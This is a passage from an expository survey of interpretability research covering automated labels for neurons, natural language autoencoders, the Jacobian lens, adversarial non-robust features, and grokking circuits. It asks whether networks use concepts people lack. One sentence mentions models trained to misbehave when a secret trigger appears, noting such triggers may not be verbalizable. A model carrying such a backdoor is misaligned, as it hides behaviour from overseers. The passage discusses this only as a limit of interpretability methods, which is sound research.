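Nobody can read examples for 34 million features, so language models now write most labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 a few passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, with the neuron's output written beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to detect. In a separate run, GPT-4 used only this description to estimate the neuron's output for each token in other passages. The description's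 score is the correlation between the estimates and the real outputs. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron's outputs for the words "the old ferry left harbour" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Given the description "boats", a model might estimate the outputs as 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1, which gives a score of 0.99. Given "travel", it might estimate 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6, which gives a score of 0.53. Someone who glanced at the two words that activated the neuron might have accepted either label.

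Bills and colleagues scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They counted 1.7% as interpretable, with scores above 0.7 on a test that included passages that strongly activated the neuron. On randomly chosen passages, about 0.2% scored above 0.7. Researchers have since applied the method to SAE features, and the Goodfire study of neuron descriptions used a version of it.

### One neuron, several labels

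A label also depends on which texts researchers search for examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues took neurons in BERT, a Google language model, and collected the sentences that activated each one most strongly in several datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another often had a different one. The same was true of directions that combined several neurons.

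Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this partly to the datasets, each of which covers a small part of possible English. Another cause is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings. The sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset are therefore often close to each other, and people will see a theme in them even if the direction as a whole represents something more complicated.

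The direction for repeated contrast in the earlier three-neuron classifier could easily mislead a researcher in this way. A researcher who used only wildlife photos would find that zebras scored highest and would label the direction "stripes". If the photos were all of board games, chessboards would score highest and the label would be "grids". In either case, the researcher would have no reason to doubt the label.

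Testing a label on several datasets, and on weak responses as well as strong ones, makes this mistake less likely but can't rule it out, because people also choose the datasets.

### Features that resist a label

A low score can have several causes, which can't be told apart from the score alone. The feature may respond to a jumble of unrelated inputs, or the model that wrote the description may have missed a simple pattern. The model that estimated the outputs may have misapplied a good description. Or the feature may stand for something that no short description captures. Bills and colleagues raised this last possibility, suggesting that language models might represent concepts that people have no words for, such as statistical patterns that matter only for predicting text, or useful abstractions that nobody has discovered yet.

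This becomes a problem when researchers use scores to decide which features to keep. Imagine a dictionary of 1,000 good features, 100 of which stand for concepts unfamiliar to people. If 80% of the familiar features get a passing score but only 10% of the unfamiliar ones do, the researchers keep 720 familiar features and 10 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar share falls from 10% to 1.4%, and someone who examined only the remaining features would conclude that almost all of the model's concepts are human ones.

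The numbers are invented, but researchers do discard features this way. Kulkarni and colleagues, for example, kept only the best-scoring features of their SAE.

In the example, a third of the 270 rejected features stand for unfamiliar concepts, so the rejects are a good place to start looking for them. A real dictionary's rejects would also include many features that stand for nothing in particular. The most promising would be those that reappear across training runs and affect the model's output, but have no label that predicts when they are active.

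### From an activation to a paragraph and back

Labelling features one at a time also assumes that the features are the right units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate whole activations into text without using a dictionary of features. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder has one part that encodes an activation and another that rebuilds it. But the first part passes the second a few paragraphs of English, at most about 500 tokens, instead of a list of feature strengths.

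Both parts start as copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a token would normally go, and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this explanation and computes an activation from it. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|²

over a large collection of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as the correct answers. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations for an activation, and training makes it more likely to write like those that led to smaller errors.

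Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

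This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this mainly by training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on readable summaries before the main training began. To create the summaries, they gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, snippets of text and asked it to imagine which four or five features a language model would be using to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This preparation alone brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

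So human vocabulary came back before the search started, because the summaries were one language model's guesses, in English, about what another might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions were deliberately leading and that this introduced unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with bold headings, persisted through the rest of training. The choice of topics may have persisted too, in which case the verbalizer would tend to describe the kinds of things Opus 4.5 included in its summaries.

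### Checking the explanations

If the two parts had developed a private code, such as using paragraph order to convey a number, the explanations would look readable but mean something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked by rewriting explanations before the reconstructor saw them. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and the damage did not grow over training. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions did more harm, but these changes also remove information. There was little sign of a code, and the reconstructor apparently relied mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

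But many of the statements in the explanations are false. For a passage about Korean royal records, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Another model checked such statements against the original text and found a substantial error rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true statements also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

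These checks cover only statements about the text the model was reading, because only those have a known answer. Statements about what the model is planning or suspects are much harder to check. One option is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would naturally end in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits repeatedly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbits to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, with the new line usually ending in "mouse" or "house". The model had therefore represented something about the coming rhyme, and the explanation had described it well enough for the edit to change it.

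The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can also guess. If an activation shows that a text is about a medieval court, the verbalizer may add a king because such texts usually have one. A linear probe or an SAE has much less capacity to make things up.

### The missing fifth to two fifths

With 0.6–0.8 of the variance explained, between 20% and 40% is missing. This missing share can't measure how much of the model's representations human language is unable to express, because it depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. Neither part of the autoencoder is perfectly trained, and the explained share was still rising slowly with more training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one for Google's Gemma 3 27B, the explained share went from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half. The text also has a length limit, so some of the missing variance may be detail that would take too long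 to write down.

The explained share also doesn't show how much people have understood. Suppose a model has a feature with no human name that is nearly always active in legal documents. If the explanation contains the words "a legal document", the reconstructor can restore the feature from those words. The feature then counts as explained, although nothing in the explanation describes it.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the explanations contained information known to be in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

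This method may still be unable to recover some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models trained to misbehave when a secret trigger appears. Such a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even if other techniques can detect it in the activations. People might understand the trigger, for instance if it were a particular date, so what a model can't verbalize about itself isn't necessarily something people can't understand.

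### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also translates activations into words, but it doesn't need a second model to write them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens finds the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text.

A language model chooses each token by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The J-lens estimates how an activation in an earlier layer would affect this final comparison. It uses a Jacobian, a table of rates that shows how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in the earlier one increases slightly. For layer ℓ, the table is

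J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in about a thousand passages. To read an activation h, researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W contains the stored token vectors, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They then look at the tokens at the top of the list.

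Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, J has the rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 2), and h is (2, 1). Then J h is (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1, 0 × 2 + 2 × 1) = (2, 2). If we leave out the rescaling, the token "spider", with the stored vector (1, 0.5), scores 2 + 1 = 3, and "ant", with (0.5, −1), scores 1 − 2 = −1, so "spider" is higher on the list.

An activation can push the model towards a word for reasons peculiar to one sentence, and averaging over many passages keeps only the general tendency. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then replaced the activation's component along the "spider" direction with one along the "ant" direction, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had evidently used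 the "spider" direction to work out its original answer.

Like Network Dissection, the lens can only return entries from a fixed list. Its list is far longer, and each direction on it comes from the model's own computation instead of labelled examples. But the entries are still tokens, mostly words and word fragments that people write, so the lens will show the nearest tokens whatever the model represents.

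### A small part with a large effect

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also measured how much of an activation the lens's directions can describe. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, enough of these directions could rebuild any activation exactly, so they allowed only a few at a time, typically up to 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of activations that these combinations can produce the J-space. An activation's word-aligned part is the combination closest to it. In the middle layers, this part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions could explain.

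The share was just as small for individual concepts. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers took the model's activation after a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The word-aligned part, made from 16 of the lens's directions, accounted for a median of 6–7% of such a vector's variance.

They then tested which part of a concept vector matters when the model reports what it has in mind. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item that had not been among its ten most likely answers. A trial succeeded if the new item rose into the top five. Swapping the word-aligned parts of the two concept vectors succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders, an equally large change, succeeded in 5%. Swapping the lens's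 own directions for the two words succeeded in 88%.

This contrast is partly built into the method. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so the part of a concept that lies along them should affect that output. A second experiment is more informative because the exchanged concept was an unstated step in the model's reasoning, like the spider. Exchanging the word-aligned part changed the final answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the remainder from altering the word-aligned part in later layers. So the small word-aligned part seems to account for most of a concept's effect in this kind of reasoning too.

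### What lies outside the words

The concept vectors are a good reason not to conclude that over 90% of a model's representations are foreign to people. The vector for rugby came from asking about rugby, a human concept, yet about 93% of a typical vector of this kind was outside the word-aligned part. For rugby, that remainder may include the rules of the game, its history or the style of an encyclopedia entry, which the 16 chosen tokens need not cover.

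Many familiar concepts also have no token of their own. The J-lens can show "phot" where the model has represented photosynthesis, or "black" where it has represented blackmail. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built another version of the lens for about 12,700 common words, including some that span several tokens, using the model's activations just before each word was due to appear. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the original lens got much worse as the word for that step grew from one token to four, while the new version did about equally well at every length.

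Other parts of the remainder track things that people can describe but would rarely mention. The researchers examined SAE features that the J-lens could not translate into relevant words. One responded to the variable in a loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third to section headings in academic papers. However, these features also received labels, so the selection effect applies here too. The examples show that the remainder contains some familiar things, but not that everything in it is familiar.

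The same information can be inside or outside the word-aligned part depending on the task. When Claude continued a passage of fixed-width text, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, the lens did show numbers, and swapping them changed the answer. In another test, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. To continue it, the model was using information outside the word-aligned part that the swap had not changed, even though the language of a text is a familiar human concept.

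Longer descriptions also recover more of an activation. Another method in the same study used short phrases instead of single tokens and explained an average of 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5. Natural language autoencoders use whole paragraphs and explain 60–80%. The three figures come from different models and different ways of measuring variance, and the autoencoders benefit from a reconstructor that can fill in what the text leaves out. Even so, the increase suggests that longer descriptions can capture much of what single words miss.

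At some positions, the J-lens's top tokens make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether the tokens reflect noise, a concept without a one-token name, or real content they fail to recognise. They have not counted how often this happens. Until someone does, and finds out which of these readings affect the model's behaviour, the J-lens can't be used to estimate how much of a model is unfamiliar.

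### Reviews and replications

Anthropic, which developed both tools and has used them to audit its models, invited outside experts to comment on the J-lens. The study's broader claim is that the J-space works like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available for conscious thought. Much of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is about that comparison, but the reviewers also discuss the lens's dependence on tokens. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues suspect that the estimate of about 25 active concepts at a time is too high because several tokens may describe one idea. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" can each have a token, while "sheepdog" may have none. A model might also distinguish a dog that does something from one that something happens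 to, and no token marks that difference. They accept that the J-lens has found representations with a special role, but expect it to capture only part of whatever space the model uses.

Neel Nanda's contribution to the commentary includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open model, which reproduced many of the main findings. It also produced a new one, because Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues or an unexpected line of verse, the lens showed tokens that mean "what does it mean?" Weakening the corresponding directions made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda calls the result preliminary and suspects that English-language models have similar representations, which the lens can't show because no English token expresses the phrase. If he is right, whether researchers notice this part of a model's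 processing depends on how its developers happened to divide text into tokens.

An independent attempt with two small GPT-2 models was less successful. It compared the J-lens with the logit lens, an older method that skips the Jacobian and compares an earlier activation directly with the stored token vectors. The J-lens was worse at predicting the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and in 22 of 23 in the larger one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found it worse at this task in Claude, but they designed it to reveal intermediate steps, and it beat the logit lens on all six of their tests of that ability. A more serious problem is that the J-lens also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens further ahead, which is closer to its purpose. The J-lens may work poorly in small models, or the logit lens may work unusually well in GPT-2.

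## What evidence is there that networks use concepts people lack?

When the J-lens returns tokens that make no sense, the model may be using an unfamiliar concept, or the lens may have failed. Evidence of an unfamiliar concept has to show both that the network uses some distinction and that people have no concept for it. Even then, people might lack only a word for it, or might need practice to learn it, as seems true of some of AlphaZero's chess concepts. The strongest claim, that people could never grasp the concept, needs even more evidence.

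### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues first argue, without relying on an experiment, that some properties of a network's activations have no description. They treat an activation as a point in a continuous space, so there are infinitely many possible activations, and any set of them defines a property. A description, whether in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols that specifies at most one property, so there are more properties than descriptions.

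The proof relies on a nineteenth-century result by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Descriptions are finite strings, so they can be put in a numbered list, with the shortest first. An infinite sequence of different activations can be numbered too. Suppose an activation has a new property exactly when the description with the same number excludes that activation. The new property then disagrees with every description on the list about at least one activation, so none of them describes it.

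Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible activations is finite. If there are N of them, there are 2ᴺ properties, and someone could in principle describe each property by listing the activations that have it. But there are too few short descriptions for all of them. Suppose each neuron in the three-neuron classifier can output only 16 different values. The layer then has 16³ = 4,096 possible activations and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ properties. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, there are only about 2²⁵⁰⁰ texts of up to 500 characters, so almost none of the properties has a description that short.

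The argument is valid, but it shows only that a network has properties nobody can describe, and the network may use none of them. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of which properties trained models use to experiments. A mercury thermometer also has indescribable properties if its column can stand at infinitely many heights, but it measures only temperature.

Every property that a trained network computes has a finite description, because the file containing its weights is finite. But a description made of billions of numbers wouldn't help anyone understand the property, so what matters is whether it has a description people could follow. Counting arguments can't settle that. Neither can the theorems Pierucci and colleagues cite, which prove that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions whether or not the functions make sense to people,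 because training selects a tiny part of that range.

### Searching with familiar labels

Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in networks, which is odd if there is so much room for unfamiliar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large universe. They think the search methods explain it, since supervised methods start from human concepts and researchers usually judge even unsupervised features by whether someone can label them. The published findings are therefore far from a random sample of what networks represent.

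That is a good reason not to conclude from the published findings that networks use only human concepts. But it isn't evidence that they use others, since a biased search would produce the same results whether or not they did. The large share of variance outside the J-lens's word-aligned part is also weak evidence for this, because some of it clearly concerns familiar things.

Better tools have also made many puzzling units look ordinary. In 2023, OpenAI's automated labels failed for nearly all of GPT-2 XL's neurons, while Cammarata now finds that only a few percent of the neuron poles in a newer model are unexplained. The two studies used different standards, but the contrast suggests that many of the early failures came from the labelling method. The remaining few percent could also be failures of method, or they could include the concepts Pierucci and colleagues have in mind.

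### What a good candidate would look like

Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate concept that people lack. Researchers can find it reliably, and changing it has reproducible effects, which are also the criteria for locating any representation. The third criterion is that human descriptions of it remain poor or keep changing while its measured behaviour stays the same.

One recommendation is to check whether independent methods find a related structure, in addition to making the usual comparison with random changes. Researchers should also choose a candidate on one set of data and test it on another. Otherwise, a large search will produce impressive results by luck. With 1,000 features and 20 possible effects, there are 20,000 combinations to test, and about 20 would pass by chance if the test has a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

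In one of Pierucci and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. Someone might label it "broken expectations". If neither this label nor any other predicted well how the feature responds to new examples, the feature would be a serious candidate for a concept people lack. They present no real feature that meets their criteria.

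The third criterion depends on how well people and their tools can describe things at the time. It can't distinguish a concept that lacks a word from one that takes practice to learn or one that is beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may turn out to have an ordinary meaning. A surprising form isn't enough to show that people lack a concept either, since the curve that Claude uses to count characters represents a familiar one.

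### Image patterns that people cannot see

The best-known experimental evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network makes a mistake. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes often affect patterns that people can't see but that do help to distinguish dogs from cats. Many researchers had regarded such mistakes as flaws in the networks.

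They call these patterns "non-robust features", but here "feature" means a pattern in the input and not one returned by an SAE. Formally, a pattern is a function f that gives each image x a score. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the pattern is useful when

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust when it stays useful under the worst permitted change δ to each image:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

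Suppose the first average is 0.3, but an invisible change can reduce it by 0.5. The pattern helps with ordinary photos, but its average on altered ones is −0.2, so it points to the wrong animal. A pattern based on ear shape might fall only from 0.8 to 0.7.

To test whether classifiers can learn from fragile patterns, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. They picked a random category for each photo, such as "cat" for a photo of a dog. They then made tiny changes to the photo until a trained classifier output "cat", and labelled it "cat". To a person, the altered photos look like ordinary photos with the wrong labels. They trained a new classifier on only these altered photos, then tested it on unaltered photos with correct labels.

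The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and a classifier trained normally reached 95.3%. On a selection of larger photos from ImageNet, the new classifier was right 87.9% of the time and the normal one 96.6%.

The changes might have added faint traces of things that people can see, such as a cat's outline. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version with a fixed rule for the labels, such as labeling every dog a cat. A classifier that learned from the visible dogs would then call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new classifiers were right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet photos, so they must have learned a good deal from the changes themselves.

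In another experiment, they rebuilt the training photos to keep mainly the patterns used by a classifier that was already hard to fool. A classifier trained on these photos in the ordinary way was also much harder to fool. This fits the idea that the fragile patterns had caused the mistakes.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both accurate and meaningful to people. Their experiments are strong evidence that networks use distinctions people don't perceive, but weak evidence that people couldn't understand those distinctions, because people can understand things they can't see. Physicists can't see ultraviolet light, for example, but they can measure it and explain how it behaves.

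### What the classifiers learned

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces their six comments. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but repeated the main experiment successfully. Most of the disagreement was about how to interpret the results.

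Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that when the labels were random, visible traces accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Goh found no evidence of this problem in the version with the fixed rule, so that version is the better evidence.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that a network can be fooled by changes that contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran altered photos so that they fooled one classifier while ten others still recognised them. These changes caused the intended mistake in a newly trained classifier less than 2% of the time, compared with 52% or 83% for ordinary adversarial changes, depending on their type. A classifier trained on the altered photos, again with labels assigned by a fixed rule, learned to match visible content to the wrong labels and classified less than 3% of ordinary photos correctly.

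Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example came from a useful pattern. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's changes neither fooled other networks nor taught them anything useful, which suggests that the changes that do transfer contain real patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates examples that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. Researchers looking for unfamiliar concepts should therefore check that a pattern also affects other networks.

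In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained classifiers on unaltered photos with wrong labels. Wallace briefly trained a network, until it was right on 63.1% of new photos, then used it to label the training photos and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A second network, trained only on these photos and their wrong labels, was right on 49.7% of correctly labelled photos. Wallace argues that the wrong labels passed on information about the first network, and that the same thing happened in the original experiment.

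Ilyas and colleagues illustrated how this could work. A network might learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network could learn the same connection from that mistake, and it would often be right about real frogs. They saw this as support for their view, since a useful pattern had still passed from one network to the other. But people can see a green background too, so labels that look absurd can teach a network something familiar. Wallace's result is a reason not to assume that every pattern learned this way is alien.

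Later work also questions how unfamiliar the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small but informative parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the networks use familiar concepts in an easily disturbed form. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as natural image features, a network should learn good general representations from them alone.

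### Interference instead of unfamiliar patterns

Another possible explanation is superposition, in which features overlap and interfere with one another. Suppose a classifier's "cat" direction has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 other features. Increasing one of those features by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the reading for "cat", but increasing all 100 adds 0.5, which might be enough to change the answer. This rarely happens in ordinary photos because few of the features are active together. Even if all 101 features were familiar to people, the change to the photo would still look like noise to them.

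Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that small networks with more superposition were easier to fool, but they hesitated to say how much this explained in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea further in networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 neurons, and again found that more superposition made them easier to fool. Training the networks on adversarial examples made them harder to fool and reduced superposition.

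Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for real networks. They trained SAEs on several versions of ResNet18, an image network. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately in the versions that were harder to fool, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Strong adversarial changes also increased the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. They couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether doing so would change how easy the network was to fool.

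These results do not rule out the explanation from 2019. If a network stops using fragile patterns, it has fewer features to store, which would also reduce superposition and make an SAE's task easier. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is enough to make a network easy to fool but is not the only possible cause. In their artificial tasks, adversarial examples made for one network fooled another 5% of the time when the two networks' features were arranged differently, and up to 98% of the time when the arrangements were similar.

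Gorton and Lewis suggest that this could explain how the classifiers learned from apparently wrong labels. A change that makes a dog look like a cat to one network may weakly activate several genuine cat features, and another network with a similar arrangement of features could learn from them. If so, the new classifier would not need any concepts that people lack. But this explanation depends on superposition being common in image networks, and Cammarata has argued that it may not be.

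Until someone identifies the patterns that the classifiers in the 2019 experiment learned, it is hard to say how unfamiliar those patterns are. Some may be describable in terms of fine detail or texture, and these experiments don't show that people couldn't understand such a description.

### Adding numbers by turning a dial

A network that adds numbers shows how unfamiliar a computation can look before researchers understand it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, they go from 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The networks first memorised their training examples and only much later learned to answer new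 ones, a phenomenon called grokking.

A person would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The networks instead turn each number into an angle, like a position on a dial with 113 marks spaced about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 60 is at 191.2 degrees and 70 is at 223.0. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

The networks represent angles by their sines and cosines. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. For inputs a and b, and a frequency ω that sets how far the dial turns for each number, a network first computes cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb). It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

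cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which it can compute from the results with a third identity. The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

One frequency is not very reliable, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. On the dial above, the correct answer, 17, scores 1, but 18 scores 0.998. The networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies. On a second dial that turns 40 times as far for each number, 17 still scores 1, but 18 scores −0.61, so the totals are 2 and 0.39.

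Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the networks' weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies. The networks' algorithm is surprising, but it uses only mathematics people already had. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls it "completely understandable". This finding is therefore evidence that networks can use familiar concepts in unexpected ways, not that they have concepts people lack.

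Modular multiplication is an even better warning that a network's algorithm can look unfamiliar because researchers analysed it the wrong way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks turn multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms, which are the powers to which a fixed base must be raised to produce each number. Earlier work had suggested that their algorithm was fundamentally different from the one for addition and less interpretable, and the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency at once. But researchers had been analysing them with a mathematical transform suited to addition. With the equivalent transform for multiplication, only a few frequencies matter.

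For example, modulo 7, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6, so the discrete logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the logarithms to get 5, and 3⁵ is 5 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 more than 7. The network can add the logarithms as angles, just as the other networks add ordinary numbers.

Before this discovery, the multiplication network might have met all three of Pierucci and colleagues' criteria. Researchers could have located its frequencies and intervened on them, but failed to find a simple description because that required a different piece of existing mathematics.

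A network may also have more than one good human description. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can add numbers without the trigonometric identities. Researchers have called the two kinds of network "clocks" and "pizzas". But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In one network that added modulo 59, a group of neurons responded to roughly every fourth number. Such a group only narrows down the answer, but combining several groups leaves one number.

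These networks were small, and people had already described their tasks exactly. The researchers could draw on centuries of mathematics about addition and multiplication. No comparable theory exists for most of what a language model does, so an unfamiliar concept there could be much harder to recognise, even if it has a simple description.

### Do networks end up with human concepts?

There is also reason to expect networks to share our concepts, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues agree that the overlap should be large, but human data doesn't guarantee that it will be complete. The labels in CIFAR-10 came from people too, and the classifiers still learned patterns that people can't see. Human writing likewise contains many statistical regularities that no writer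 has noticed.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, holds that the world itself makes some concepts more useful than others, so very different learners should arrive at many of the same ones. If so, networks would share many concepts with people even without learning from human data. "Tree" is a useful concept for almost any learner, because recognising a tree lets it predict roots, leaves and growth. The hypothesis gives less reason to expect people and networks to share concepts that are useful only for a special task, such as predicting the next token.

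Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea about AI models, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Pierucci and colleagues describe it as the claim that more capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. One way to test this is to give two models the same inputs and compare which inputs each treats as similar.

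Such comparisons can mislead if the similarity score changes simply because the models are larger. After correcting for model size, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence that models share an overall structure, but different models still placed the same inputs close together. The researchers call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. For example, two models might both place zebras next to horses, while only one of them places zebras closer to bridges than to teapots.

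Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could learn the same distinction without any person having a concept for it, so even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they agree with people. Adversarial examples come close to demonstrating this. In Nakkiran's tests, ordinary adversarial changes to a photo often produced the same wrong answer in a separately trained network, while a person would still see the original object. Ilyas and colleagues found that such changes also transferred between networks with different designs, more often to the designs that learned best from the altered photos. The networks seem to share patterns because those patterns are in the data, whether or not people can see them.

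Two networks can also agree about which images are neighbours while using different concepts. One might place zebras near horses because of their shape, and the other because of the grass behind them. To tell which concept each network uses, researchers would need photos in which shape and background suggest different neighbours.

To show that networks share concepts with people, researchers have to compare the two directly. Pierucci and colleagues also discuss the universal representation hypothesis, according to which the features that many networks share are especially likely to match activity in the human brain. If researchers confirmed this, agreement between models would be useful evidence of agreement with people, though a match with brain activity still wouldn't show that people could put the concept into words.

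Smell illustrates that last difference. Many people find smells hard to name, though how hard depends a lot on their language. Pierucci and colleagues describe a neural network that maps molecules by odour. The map preserves the relationships people perceive between smells and predicts how distantly related animals respond to them. The network has therefore learned distinctions that people also make, including some they may have no words for.

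## Can people learn a model's concepts or name them with new words?

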